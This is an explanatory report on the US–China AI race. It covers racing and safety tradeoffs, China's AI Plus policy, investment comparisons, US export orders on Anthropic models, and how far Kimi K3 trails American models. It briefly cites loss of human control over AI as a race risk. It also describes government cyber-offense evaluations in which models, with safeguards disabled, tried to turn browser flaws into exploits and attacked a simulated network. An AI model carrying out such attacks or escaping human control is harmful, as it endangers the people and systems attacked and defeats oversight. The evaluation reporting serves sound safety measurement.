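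The usual precedent for a decisive advantage is the atomic bomb. The United States tested its first in July 1945. The Soviet Union, helped by spies in the Manhattan Project, tested one in August 1949, about four years earlier than the CIA had thought most likely. Between the two tests, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it couldn't prevent Soviet control of Eastern Europe or the blockade of Berlin. It could perhaps have used its bombs to stop the Soviet programme, but American leaders were unwilling to start that war. Arbel and Tokson argue that a lead in AI would likewise become permanent only if the leader used it to conquer or permanently disable its rival, and no American politician has campaigned for that.

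Unlike an atomic bomb, a strong AI model can help build the next one, so the atomic monopoly of the 1940s doesn't prove that an AI lead would be brief. It does show that a large technical lead is hard to turn into political control, even for a country that has just won a world war.

On this evidence, an American lead is worth having and could plausibly become decisive, but nobody has shown that it will. The space race had a finish line because Kennedy picked one and the Soviet leadership accepted it. The AI race is very different in this respect, because Washington has not picked a finish line and Beijing has not accepted one.

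### How far China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, calls the race "a dangerous fiction". He means the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, in order to dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

Chinese government documents partly support his argument. China's AI Plus initiative, its main programme for using AI across the economy, does not mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions it cautiously, saying that the country will "explore" development paths for it. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. According to Transformer, the government has also made no concerted effort to gather the country's computing power in one place,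 which a state AGI project would probably need. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, describes the leadership as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is very enthusiastic about AI but not particularly interested in AGI.

Many Chinese developers are interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI). Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that DeepSeek's goal was AGI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, described AGI as a starting point on the way to superintelligence. The founders of Z.ai have said similar things. These companies have much less money and computing power than their American rivals, so their stated goals are better evidence of what they want than of what they can build. But American companies have the same goals, and critics of the race take those companies' goals seriously.

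Chinese officials also talk about leadership. In October 2018 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that AI was an important means of gaining the initiative in global technological competition. The 2017 national plan had already set a date for leading the world. Edelman had doubts about the American race, but he thought the idea was "more baked into the dynamic in China" than in the United States, which makes the podcast weak evidence that Americans invented the contest.

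The critics are probably right that China's government is not running a crash programme to build superintelligence, though a secret programme would be hard to rule out. A government can also deny being in a race it has just lost, as the Soviet Union did after Apollo. But the evidence from China fits a broader competition in which the government wants economic strength and technological independence, while some Chinese companies want AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism works well against the claim that the two governments are racing towards the same goal, but less well against the simpler claim that both countries want to lead in AI.

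### The cost of racing for safety

Officials can take risks because they believe they are in a race, whether or not one exists. A 2019 article in Foreign Affairs warned that the perception of a race would push countries to deploy unsafe AI systems. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, has since openly accepted something like that risk. He wrote, in an order directing the military to put AI into more of its systems, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means making an AI pursue the goals people intend.

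Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence. The United States could lose. The two countries could go to war, perhaps because one feared the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. Or people could lose control of the AI, in which case it would hardly matter who had built it. A race makes loss of control more likely because developers have less time for safety research, governments become more secretive, and scientists in the two countries find it harder to work together.

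Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of this problem, which Rendall and colleagues cite. Each team has some level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the first to build the AI is the team with the highest value of

c − s

and s is also the probability that its AI turns out to be safe. Imagine two teams that know each other's capability and consider defeat as bad as disaster. The weaker team will give up nearly all its safety for a chance to win. The stronger team can afford only as much safety as it has lead. If it is 0.6 ahead, it can choose a safety level of about 0.6, leaving a 40 percent chance of disaster. If it is 0.1 ahead, the chance of disaster is about 90 percent.

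The numbers are artificial, and the model assumes a single winner, which critics of the race would dispute. But it shows why people who fear AI can reach opposite conclusions about what the United States should do. In the model, a close race is very dangerous, and either making the teams less hostile or helping the safer team get further ahead would reduce the danger.

Anthropic prefers the larger lead, arguing that developers under pressure from close rivals will skip tests and that governments will hesitate to regulate them. It also notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. Aschenbrenner also wanted a lead that the United States could partly "cash in" by spending extra months on safety. He thought Washington could then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime. Vice President JD Vance has warned that a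 pause could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

The fear of falling behind is a serious objection to an American pause without a Chinese one. But the case for a larger lead depends on the leader using some of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would do so, given how little interest it had shown in whether superintelligence would be aligned. They also doubt that China would wait quietly while the United States pulled away, or accept American terms afterwards. The history of the bomb supports them on the second point. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic weapons, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused.

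Arbel and Tokson want to avoid the choice between racing and pausing. Governments regulate medicines, cars and power plants without asking whether each rule might help China, and Arbel and Tokson think AI rules should likewise be judged by their benefits and drawbacks. Developers would still compete, but they would have time to test their systems. The strength of this argument depends on how long the tests would take. A rule that delayed American developers by two weeks would hardly affect a lead of several months, but a year's delay could end it. Neither Anthropic nor its critics estimate the delay, although an estimate would settle a good part of their disagreement.

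A few people hold both positions. Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, told a House committee that the United States should outcompete China commercially and militarily. He also said the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived", and that the two countries might need a treaty. By the spring of 2026, the two governments were weighing official talks on AI.

Talk of a race may make such a treaty harder to reach. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said the plan's first sentence, about global dominance, had made things very difficult for people in China who were arguing for safeguards.

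### An arms race or a contest in diffusion

American officials often call the competition an arms race. Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, has used the phrase, and so has an analyst at Wedbush Securities quoted by The Hill. Like the space race, an arms race involves two governments trying to outdo each other, but it has no finish line. Each country builds more weapons because the other has, and both can end up less safe. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma. If AI is an arms race, the two governments would be expected to become more secretive and their armed forces to become major customers. A country that is falling behind might consider attacking its rival's data centres, which has no real parallel in the race to the Moon. Any agreement to stop would need inspections, which would be difficult because AI systems are much harder to count than missiles.

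In some ways, the United States and China are behaving like Cold War enemies. Hegseth wants military AI quickly, and Anthropic reports that the Chinese military is buying DeepSeek models for uses that include coordinating drone swarms. In other ways, they are not. DeepSeek published the method behind R1, and in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

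Others see a contest in diffusion, in which the country that uses AI most widely gains the most, even if its models are slightly worse. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares winning this contest to securing oil, and winning a military one to building nuclear weapons. On this view, electricity, prices and trained workers matter about as much as the best model. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, applies the idea to the Cold War, arguing that the Soviets could match many American breakthroughs but American companies turned new technology into products that ordinary people used.

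Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, expects the contest to have more than one winner. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he writes that American companies may keep the lead in the most advanced AI services while Chinese companies spread cheaper models abroad and put AI into factories and machines. He and Jim Mitre, a RAND researcher, had earlier divided the competition into at least five races, including one to bring AI into the economy and one to bring it into national security agencies. Kahl thought that by January 2026 the best American and Chinese models were already nearly equal for routine work such as translation and customer service. Edelman says some American companies privately admit to using Chinese models, despite their unease, because the models cost about 5 percent as much.

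Anthropic objects that the most capable models also tend to win customers, and that large companies had been slower to adopt Chinese open-weight models than the publicity suggested. Capability probably does win customers for difficult work, such as finding security flaws or doing AI research, where a better model can be worth almost any price, but it matters much less for translating a memo. The contest in diffusion is therefore a better description of most of the economy than of the military and research uses that worry Anthropic.

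It also fits much of the Action Plan, which compares AI to the space race but says a few pages later that the main obstacle to benefiting from AI is slow adoption, and not necessarily a shortage of good models. Adoption is especially slow in large organisations and in fields such as health care. Apollo did not face this obstacle, because it could succeed without anyone outside NASA using the rocket.

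## China's AI Plus initiative and American private investment

During the space race, the governments on both sides directed and paid for the work. Many people say that in the AI race the Chinese state directs its AI industry while American companies follow the market, which is only partly true. China's government has had a detailed national plan for AI since 2017, but most of the leading Chinese developers started without instructions from Beijing. Although private investors pay for nearly all American frontier models, an order from the Trump administration in June 2026 led Anthropic to take its two best models offline.

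### The 2017 plan

China's cabinet, the State Council, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The targets below come from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), produced by specialists on Chinese technology policy.

| By | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | 150 billion yuan | 1 trillion yuan |
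| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies | 400 billion yuan | 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's main centre of AI innovation | 1 trillion yuan | 10 trillion yuan |

A trillion yuan was worth about $150 billion at the time. The drafters admitted that China lacked major original results in core algorithms and high-end chips. Their research priorities included swarm intelligence and brain-inspired computing. Google researchers had published the transformer only a month earlier, so the drafters could hardly have had today's models in mind.

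The Ministry of Science and Technology got an office to carry out the plan, and other ministries wrote more detailed plans of their own. The industry ministry's three-year plan included some concrete measures of progress, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). In November 2017 the science ministry picked four companies to lead in particular fields: Baidu in self-driving cars, Alibaba in city management, Tencent in medical imaging and iFlytek in speech recognition. The ministry chose these companies, which were already working in those fields, before DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai existed.

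The State Council expected funding to come mainly from the market, with public money as a guide. One of the plan's basic principles is "Market-Dominant", which means that companies choose which technologies to develop while officials plan, support and regulate. But another principle praises the socialist system's ability "to concentrate forces to do major undertakings", which sounds much more like the Apollo program. Chinese officials have since relied on the market for most AI models and concentrated state efforts on chips.

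A plan like AI Plus is closer to a list of priorities than a budget. Provincial and city officials read it as a guide to what Beijing will reward, and many then look for local companies to support. This can quickly produce a lot of activity, but also a lot of duplication. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

### AI Plus

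A month after that remark, the State Council released the AI Plus initiative, which focuses on using AI in six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets targets of more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030 for "new generation" smart devices and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. It does not specify what total these percentages refer to. The plan also calls for China to become a "smart society" by 2035.

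These targets are less demanding than they look, and much less clearly defined than the goal of landing on the Moon. The State Council does not say whether the percentages refer to people, households or companies. Its examples of smart devices include AI-powered phones, internet-connected cars, home appliances and watches. If a phone with a built-in assistant counts, manufacturers could get most of the way to 70 percent by selling people replacements for their old phones, even if the buyers never used the assistant.

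The State Council addressed AI Plus to provincial governments and national ministries, which are supposed to work out the details. One result is the National Development and Reform Commission and National Energy Administration's *Promoting the High-Quality Development of “Artificial Intelligence+” Energy* (2025), which calls for several world-leading research centres in that field. In manufacturing, officials plan to select 1,000 companies as models for others, according to *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The State Council's document covers more areas, including crop breeding, care for the elderly and government paperwork, and encourages universities to give course credit for contributing to open-source software.

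In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his 2026 testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan of Brookings described three priorities in Chinese AI: cheaper and more efficient models, wide adoption, and AI in physical products such as robots and cars. The last two closely fit AI Plus. Chinese developers pursue the first more out of necessity, because they have fewer advanced chips and less money than American ones. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* cites both policy and necessity, and their effects are hard to separate. A company that cannot afford to train the largest model has a good reason to sell a cheaper one, even without a government plan.

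### How the Chinese state supports and controls developers

Much of the state's money reaches companies through guidance funds. A government puts in some of the capital, asks other investors for the rest, and hires managers to buy shares in companies that fit its priorities. The best-known example is a national venture capital fund for which officials hope to raise $138 billion over about 20 years, largely from local governments and private investors. Chan says it will invest heavily in robots and other physical uses of AI, though the fund is meant for young companies in many kinds of advanced technology.

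Governments also make computing cheaper. Under AI Plus, officials are to link data centres into a national network and move more computing to western China, where land and electricity cost less. Several cities give companies vouchers that pay part of the bill for rented computing. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (about $84 million) in vouchers in July 2025. That helps a small company writing software for hospitals a great deal, but it would pay for very little of a frontier developer's computing.

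Procurement may matter more, because officials can give developers a market by buying AI for schools, hospitals and government offices, and the State Council wants them to. After R1's success, local governments rushed to install DeepSeek's models. In February 2025 the Futian district of Shenzhen introduced 70 "digital employees" for jobs such as checking documents. DeepSeek may not have earned much from this, since its models are open-weight.

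The state can also give companies orders. Since 2023, companies have had to register chatbots and similar services with the authorities before offering them to the Chinese public. Beijing has also told companies to limit their purchases of Nvidia chips, even when Washington allowed the sales. Executives know that displeasing the government can seriously harm a company. In November 2020, regulators halted the initial public offering of Ant, a financial affiliate of Alibaba, two days before trading was due to begin. It would have been the largest in history.

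Together, these powers give the Chinese government considerable influence over AI companies, but they aren't evidence that it designed the companies' models or decided when to release them.

### A hedge fund, a university and a food-delivery company

DeepSeek, which a hedge fund financed, is the clearest case of a developer the state did not plan. Chinese regulators had even been tightening the rules on the kind of trading that paid for it.

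Z.ai has much closer ties to the state. Researchers at Tsinghua University, a public university in Beijing, spun the company out of their laboratory in 2019. Alibaba, Tencent and several local governments invested in it. In March 2025 investors backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put in about 1.8 billion yuan, or $250 million. Z.ai then raised more than $500 million by selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The company can fairly be called state-backed, though the backing came from rival cities that wanted an AI company to expand locally rather than from a single national programme.

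Yang Zhilin, a young AI researcher, founded Moonshot in 2023 with venture capital. Alibaba soon bought about 36 percent of the company for roughly $800 million, even though it was also developing its own Qwen models. Alibaba makes its money mainly from online shopping and cloud computing, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, mainly from advertising. Both can use income from other businesses to pay for AI research, much as Google does.

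In June 2026 Meituan, a food delivery company, released LongCat 2.0, a model trained entirely on Chinese chips. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that within weeks it was among the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can choose between models from many developers. Programmers on OpenRouter tend to care a lot about price, so this doesn't make LongCat one of the three best models in the world, but it does show how many kinds of Chinese company can now build a good one. Gul compares this to Uber Eats, Intel and Stanford each having their own model.

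### Many competitors instead of one programme

In China, dozens of companies divide up a limited supply of advanced chips, and many of them use their chips for similar experiments. A single state programme can put all its people and equipment to work on one design, so China's arrangement would be poorly suited to the task if the government's main goal were to build the world's most capable model as soon as possible.

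Having several developers also has advantages. The Soviet Moon programme depended on one rocket, the N-1, and never recovered from its failures. In China, as Gul points out, one or two developers could fail badly without taking the country out of the competition. New ideas also have more chances of finding support. A ministry choosing a national champion in 2023 would probably not have picked DeepSeek, which a hedge fund manager founded in Hangzhou that year.

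Chinese developers remain competitors, but they avoid some of the duplication by publishing their work, which lets each build on the others' results. DeepSeek, for example, developed a technique called sparse attention. A transformer normally compares each new token with every earlier one, which requires a lot of computation for long texts. With sparse attention, the model selects the earlier tokens most likely to matter and applies full attention only to those. Z.ai and others have since adopted the technique, Chan told the committee.

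Chinese AI companies have to find customers or investors, so unlike the Soviet design bureaus, they may have to drop out if they fall behind. Kai-Fu Lee, who had called AlphaGo's victories China's Sputnik moment, founded the developer 01.AI in 2023 and stopped training the largest models about two years later. However, a city that has put money into a company may be reluctant to let it fail.

### The investment figures

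The most common evidence that American AI runs on private money comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). It puts private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The ratio exaggerates a real difference in what the two countries spend.

The count covers money investors put into private companies. It leaves out what large companies spend on their own research and data centres, so it misses most of the AI spending at Alibaba, ByteDance, Google and Meta. DeepSeek barely appears because its money in 2025 came from its founder's own fund. The count also excludes much of what the Chinese state invests.

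There are figures for some of the missing money, although they cover different years and different kinds of spending:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment in 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Large companies' own spending | $650 billion planned by four companies for 2026 | $53 billion planned by Alibaba over three years |
| Public money | $20.4 billion in contracts and grants, 2013–2024 | $184 billion from government funds, 2000–2023 |

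The figures for company spending come from Chan. The four American companies are Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The $184 billion comes from *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), a summary of the Stanford report by the Chinese news outlet Caixin.

The $184 billion averages a little under $8 billion a year over 24 years. If Chinese funds had invested that much in 2025, China's total would have been about $20 billion, and the American lead would have been about 14 to 1 instead of 23 to 1. The funds probably invested more than their long-run average in recent years, so the true ratio could be even lower. But the money was spread across more than 9,000 companies, an average of less than $20 million each, and most of them made things like cameras and factory software.

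The four large American companies also plan to spend far more than Alibaba, an average of more than $160 billion each in 2026 compared with about $18 billion a year under Alibaba's plan. Most of this money goes into data centres, which also serve customers whose work is unrelated to frontier models. Even so, adding any plausible estimate of Chinese state money would not close the gap.

The American total also calls for some caution, because a few very large deals account for much of it and some investors sell to the companies they invest in. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. The money bought real computing, but adding such investments to the cloud companies' spending on data centres would count some of the money twice.

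American private investment in 2025 nearly equaled the entire cost of Apollo, which was about $309 billion in today's money. The four companies plan to spend twice that in 2026. In the 1960s, only governments spent this much to beat a rival in technology, but now a few companies spend it in a single year in the hope of making a profit.

### What the American government does

Compared with these sums, the American government is a small investor. It awarded $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants over 12 years, an average of $1.7 billion a year, although a count like this would miss classified work. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. At their full value, the four contracts would equal about 0.3 percent of that year's private investment.

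The government has more influence over electricity. American data centres will use about 426 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, or 9 percent of the country's demand, according to an International Energy Agency estimate cited by Chan. Developers can buy their own generators, but they need government permits to install them and often wait years to connect to the grid. The Action Plan's exemptions and offers of federal land were meant to shorten those delays. China, whose largest grid companies are state-owned, added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. State direction seems to have worked very well in this part of the competition.

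Trump has also interfered with private companies more directly. In August 2025 his administration acquired about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants that Congress had already approved. Stargate was never purely private either. One of its first investors, as Stanford HAI notes, was MGX, which belongs to a group of companies controlled by the government of Abu Dhabi.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that an AI company can sell to the government without depending on it. In February 2026 the Pentagon insisted on the right to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic had plenty of other customers, so it could refuse the government in a way that few of NASA's contractors could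 have.

In early June Trump signed an order inviting developers to voluntarily let officials examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department went further and ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had tightly restricted access to Mythos because of its hacking abilities, but had released Fable, a more limited version, to the public that week. It took both models offline. The Associated Press report *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (ABC News, 2026) called the Commerce Department's order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models.

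American law can treat giving technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The order therefore covered some of Anthropic's own employees. The company had no quick way to check the nationality of every customer, which probably explains why it cut off Americans as well.

Anthropic complained that officials had not specified their security concerns, and said any power to block a model should come from a fair and transparent legal process. The administration blamed the company, with a senior official claiming that it had responded badly to warnings about Fable's vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, discussed the "unprecedented" controls in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls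 Directive"* (2026). A voluntary system had become compulsory in less than two weeks.

The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with officials on procedures for future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The department kept the right to restore the restrictions. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal".

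Washington's next step was much less forceful. On 29 September 2026, after a series of safety failures at AI companies, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

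The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead a new AI task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). In early December, its leaders and the companies agreed on deadlines, including 31 December for hiring outside safety auditors. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord is still nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*), but the companies have known since June that the government has other ways to get what it wants.

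### Neither system is like Apollo

With the government as Apollo's only customer, a contractor that disagreed with NASA about where to go had nobody else to sell to.

American AI companies choose their own goals and sell to millions of customers. The government can delay or block a model, as it did in June, but it did not ask Anthropic to build one. Chinese companies operate under a more detailed national plan and have more reason to fear their government, but they also choose most of their own projects and sell mainly to businesses and consumers. The Chinese state does have a larger role, as the usual contrast between the two systems suggests, but Beijing does not run China's laboratories the way NASA ran Apollo.

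Apollo would have stopped if Congress had cut its funding, but Alibaba and Google would almost certainly keep developing AI if the US and Chinese governments stopped spending on it. Losing the interest of investors and customers would hurt these companies much more, a danger NASA's contractors never faced.

China's effort to make its own advanced chips is a closer match to the space race. The government has set a clear goal of self-sufficiency and supports the makers of chipmaking equipment, while Huawei coordinates many of the companies involved. Chan compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. But Chinese developers also buy the chips commercially to train and run their models.

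### How widely people use AI

AI Plus is meant to get people and companies to use AI, so surveys of use are a better test of it than investment totals. S&P Global's *China leads the charge in GenAI adoption in Asia-Pacific* (2026) reports the highest Chinese figure, with 89 percent of online adults saying they had used AI tools in the past year, compared with 86 percent in India and 79 percent in South Korea. The Chinese figure had nearly doubled since 2024. About half of the Chinese users said they used AI both at work and in their personal lives.

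The official figures are much lower. The China Internet Network Information Center, a government body, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5 percent of the population and about 46 percent of internet users. Rapid growth over the following year probably explains only part of the gap. S&P Global surveyed only adults who were online, while the official 36.5 percent is a share of everyone, including small children and elderly villagers without smartphones. People who answer online surveys may also be keener on new technology than most.

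The China Youth and Children Research Center surveyed more than 8,500 school students in seven regions between June and August 2025. More than 60 percent had used AI, but fewer than one in five used it regularly (Zou, 2026, *Large number of Chinese students using AI tools, nationwide survey finds*). Figures for adults who used AI in the past year can also include people who tried a chatbot only once.

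In an August 2025 national survey by academic economists, 54.6 percent of US adults aged 18 to 64 said they had used generative AI. That is higher than the official Chinese share from two months earlier but far lower than the 89 percent from 2026. The surveys differ too much in date and design to show which country is ahead.

The public relations firm Edelman surveyed 5,000 people in several countries and found that Chinese respondents of all ages were much more open to using AI than Americans, according to Semafor's *Trust in AI higher for China, Brazil residents than for Americans* (2025). This could make AI Plus easier to carry out, although people who are open to using AI don't always have a use for it.

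Estimates of how many businesses use AI depend heavily on what the survey asks. In autumn 2025, about 10 percent of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. When the bureau began asking about use in any business function, the share rose to roughly 17 percent. A company where one manager uses a chatbot to write emails might answer no to the first question and yes to the second.

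China's strongest claim to an advantage is in manufacturing. It installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Most industrial robots repeat fixed movements and need no frontier model, so this figure is better evidence of China's ability to build and install machines than of its use of AI. But it gives Chinese companies a large manufacturing base to build on if robots with more general abilities become useful. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

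American developers earn far more from their models than Chinese developers do. Chan attributes this to the American preference for closed models, which customers have to pay for. Chinese developers often give their models away and try to make money from cloud computing and support.

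## Kimi K3 and how far Chinese models trail American ones

Estimates published within a few weeks of Kimi K3's release on 16 July 2026 put the American lead at anywhere from about six weeks to most of a year. None depended on secret information, because anyone could pay to use K3 and most of its American rivals. Moonshot had also promised to publish K3's weights by the end of July. The estimates differed because people tested different abilities and converted test scores into months in different ways.

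### What Moonshot claimed

Moonshot published results for K3 and its American rivals on 35 benchmarks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. The oldest of the three American models came out only seven weeks before K3.

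If every benchmark counted equally, K3 would have been roughly level with OpenAI's best public model and behind Anthropic's. But Moonshot chose the 35 benchmarks, and 24 of them tested either vision or agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. None tested hacking, biology, chemistry or the handling of very long documents, and they included little difficult mathematics.

Outside tests of K3 gave mixed results. It came first on WebDev Arena, which compares web pages built by models. It matched Fable 5 on KernelBench, which tests how well a model writes low-level code for AI chips. This skill is useful in AI research because faster code lets a developer run more experiments on the same chips. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old.

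K3 may also have needed more parameters to do as well as it did. Based on a remark by another company's chief executive, scaling01 guesses that Opus 4.8 has around 1.5 trillion, a little over half of K3's 2.8 trillion.

### What two governments found

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a joint assessment of K3 a week after its release (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It covers only hacking, one of the abilities missing from Moonshot's list. The testers gave K3 two main tasks.

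The first was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model starts with a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack, earning credit for each stage it reaches. It might first crash the program, then read and write memory that should be off limits, then take control of what the program does next. The last and most severe stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the victim's machine.

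K3 scored 32 percent overall, compared with 24 percent for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking until then. But K3 reached the last stage on none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20. Bad luck can't explain this difference, because with no successes in 41 tries, K3's true success rate on flaws like these could be as high as about 7 percent, but not plausibly near the strongest models' rate of about half.

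The second task, "The Last Ones", was a simulated attack on a company network. The network has about 20 computers in four sections, and the attack takes 32 steps, each of which makes the next possible. The testers estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours. They gave K3 ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5.

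K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, while two closed models had done so in six and seven out of ten. Ten attempts is a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 30 percent would finish at most once in about 15 percent of sets of ten attempts. The averages are more reliable than the count of complete attacks, and K3 is well behind the best American models on average but clearly ahead of GLM-5.2.

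The testers describe the results as preliminary. They could run only some of their usual tests because of the way K3 was hosted. Their overall estimate of K3's hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models. The simulated network also had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a way through. K3's single success therefore suggests that it could attack a small, badly defended company once someone had given it access to the network, but it is much weaker evidence that K3 could attack a well-defended organisation such as a bank.

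This kind of test may underestimate open-weight models. In a separate post on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI's testers say they think they slightly underestimated both models because they made no special effort to find the prompts and tools that would get the most out of them. A determined user with the weights could also train a model further for hacking, which the testers did not do.

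Cost is another reason for doubt, because the testers gave every model the same number of tokens although token prices vary widely between developers. At list prices, one full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro. The extra attempts would help if V4-Pro failed at random, but much less if it always got stuck at the same step. GLM-5.2 kept pace with a newer Claude model as far as step 11 and then stalled.

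In the joint assessment, the testers turned off the American models' safeguards, so those models did better than the versions the public can use. This was reasonable because the aim was to compare what the models could do, and K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Turning off the safeguards might account for a few steps of the simulated attack, but hardly for the difference between 0 and 20 on ExploitBench.

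### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Hacking is only one ability, so a broader comparison has to combine many benchmarks. Some benchmarks are much harder than others, and few models have been tested on all of them. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, handles both problems with item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare students who took different exams.

The method gives each model one number, its capability. It gives each benchmark two numbers. One is its difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50 percent. The other is its slope, which describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. Then

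expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A computer searches for the set of numbers that best predicts all the real scores. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

On this scale, K3 scores 157.3 and Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5. For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.2, the formula predicts about 61 percent for K3 and 82 percent for Fable 5. For a much easier benchmark, with a difficulty of 130 and the same slope, it predicts more than 99 percent for both. Two models can therefore look equal on an old test and far apart on a new one, and a simple average of benchmark scores can hide a real gap.

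The index also has a weakness, because it reduces a model's ability to a single number even though a model can be much better at some tasks than others. K3 was excellent at building web pages but mediocre at hard mathematics, and its score of 157.3 combines the two.

### From scores to months

There are two simple ways to estimate K3's lag from its score. The first is to find the earliest American model that scored at least as high. That was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 158.6. It was released on 5 March 2026, which puts K3 about 4.4 months behind.

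The second is to divide the gap in points by the top score's rise of about 14 points a year. Fable 5, the best American model on the index when K3 came out, was 5.15 points ahead, so

lag = 5.15 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 4.4 months.

The close agreement is partly luck, because K3's score is uncertain. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent range of 154.7 to 159.7. If K3's true score were at the bottom of that range, the first American model to match it would be GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, and the lag would be about 7 months. If it were at the top, the first would be GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, and the lag would be under 3 months.

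The same calculations for DeepSeek-V3.2, a leading Chinese model of December 2025, give a longer lag and an even wider range:

| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 1 December 2025 | 16 July 2026 |
| ECI score | 144.6 | 157.3 |
| First American model to match it | o3, April 2025 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 |
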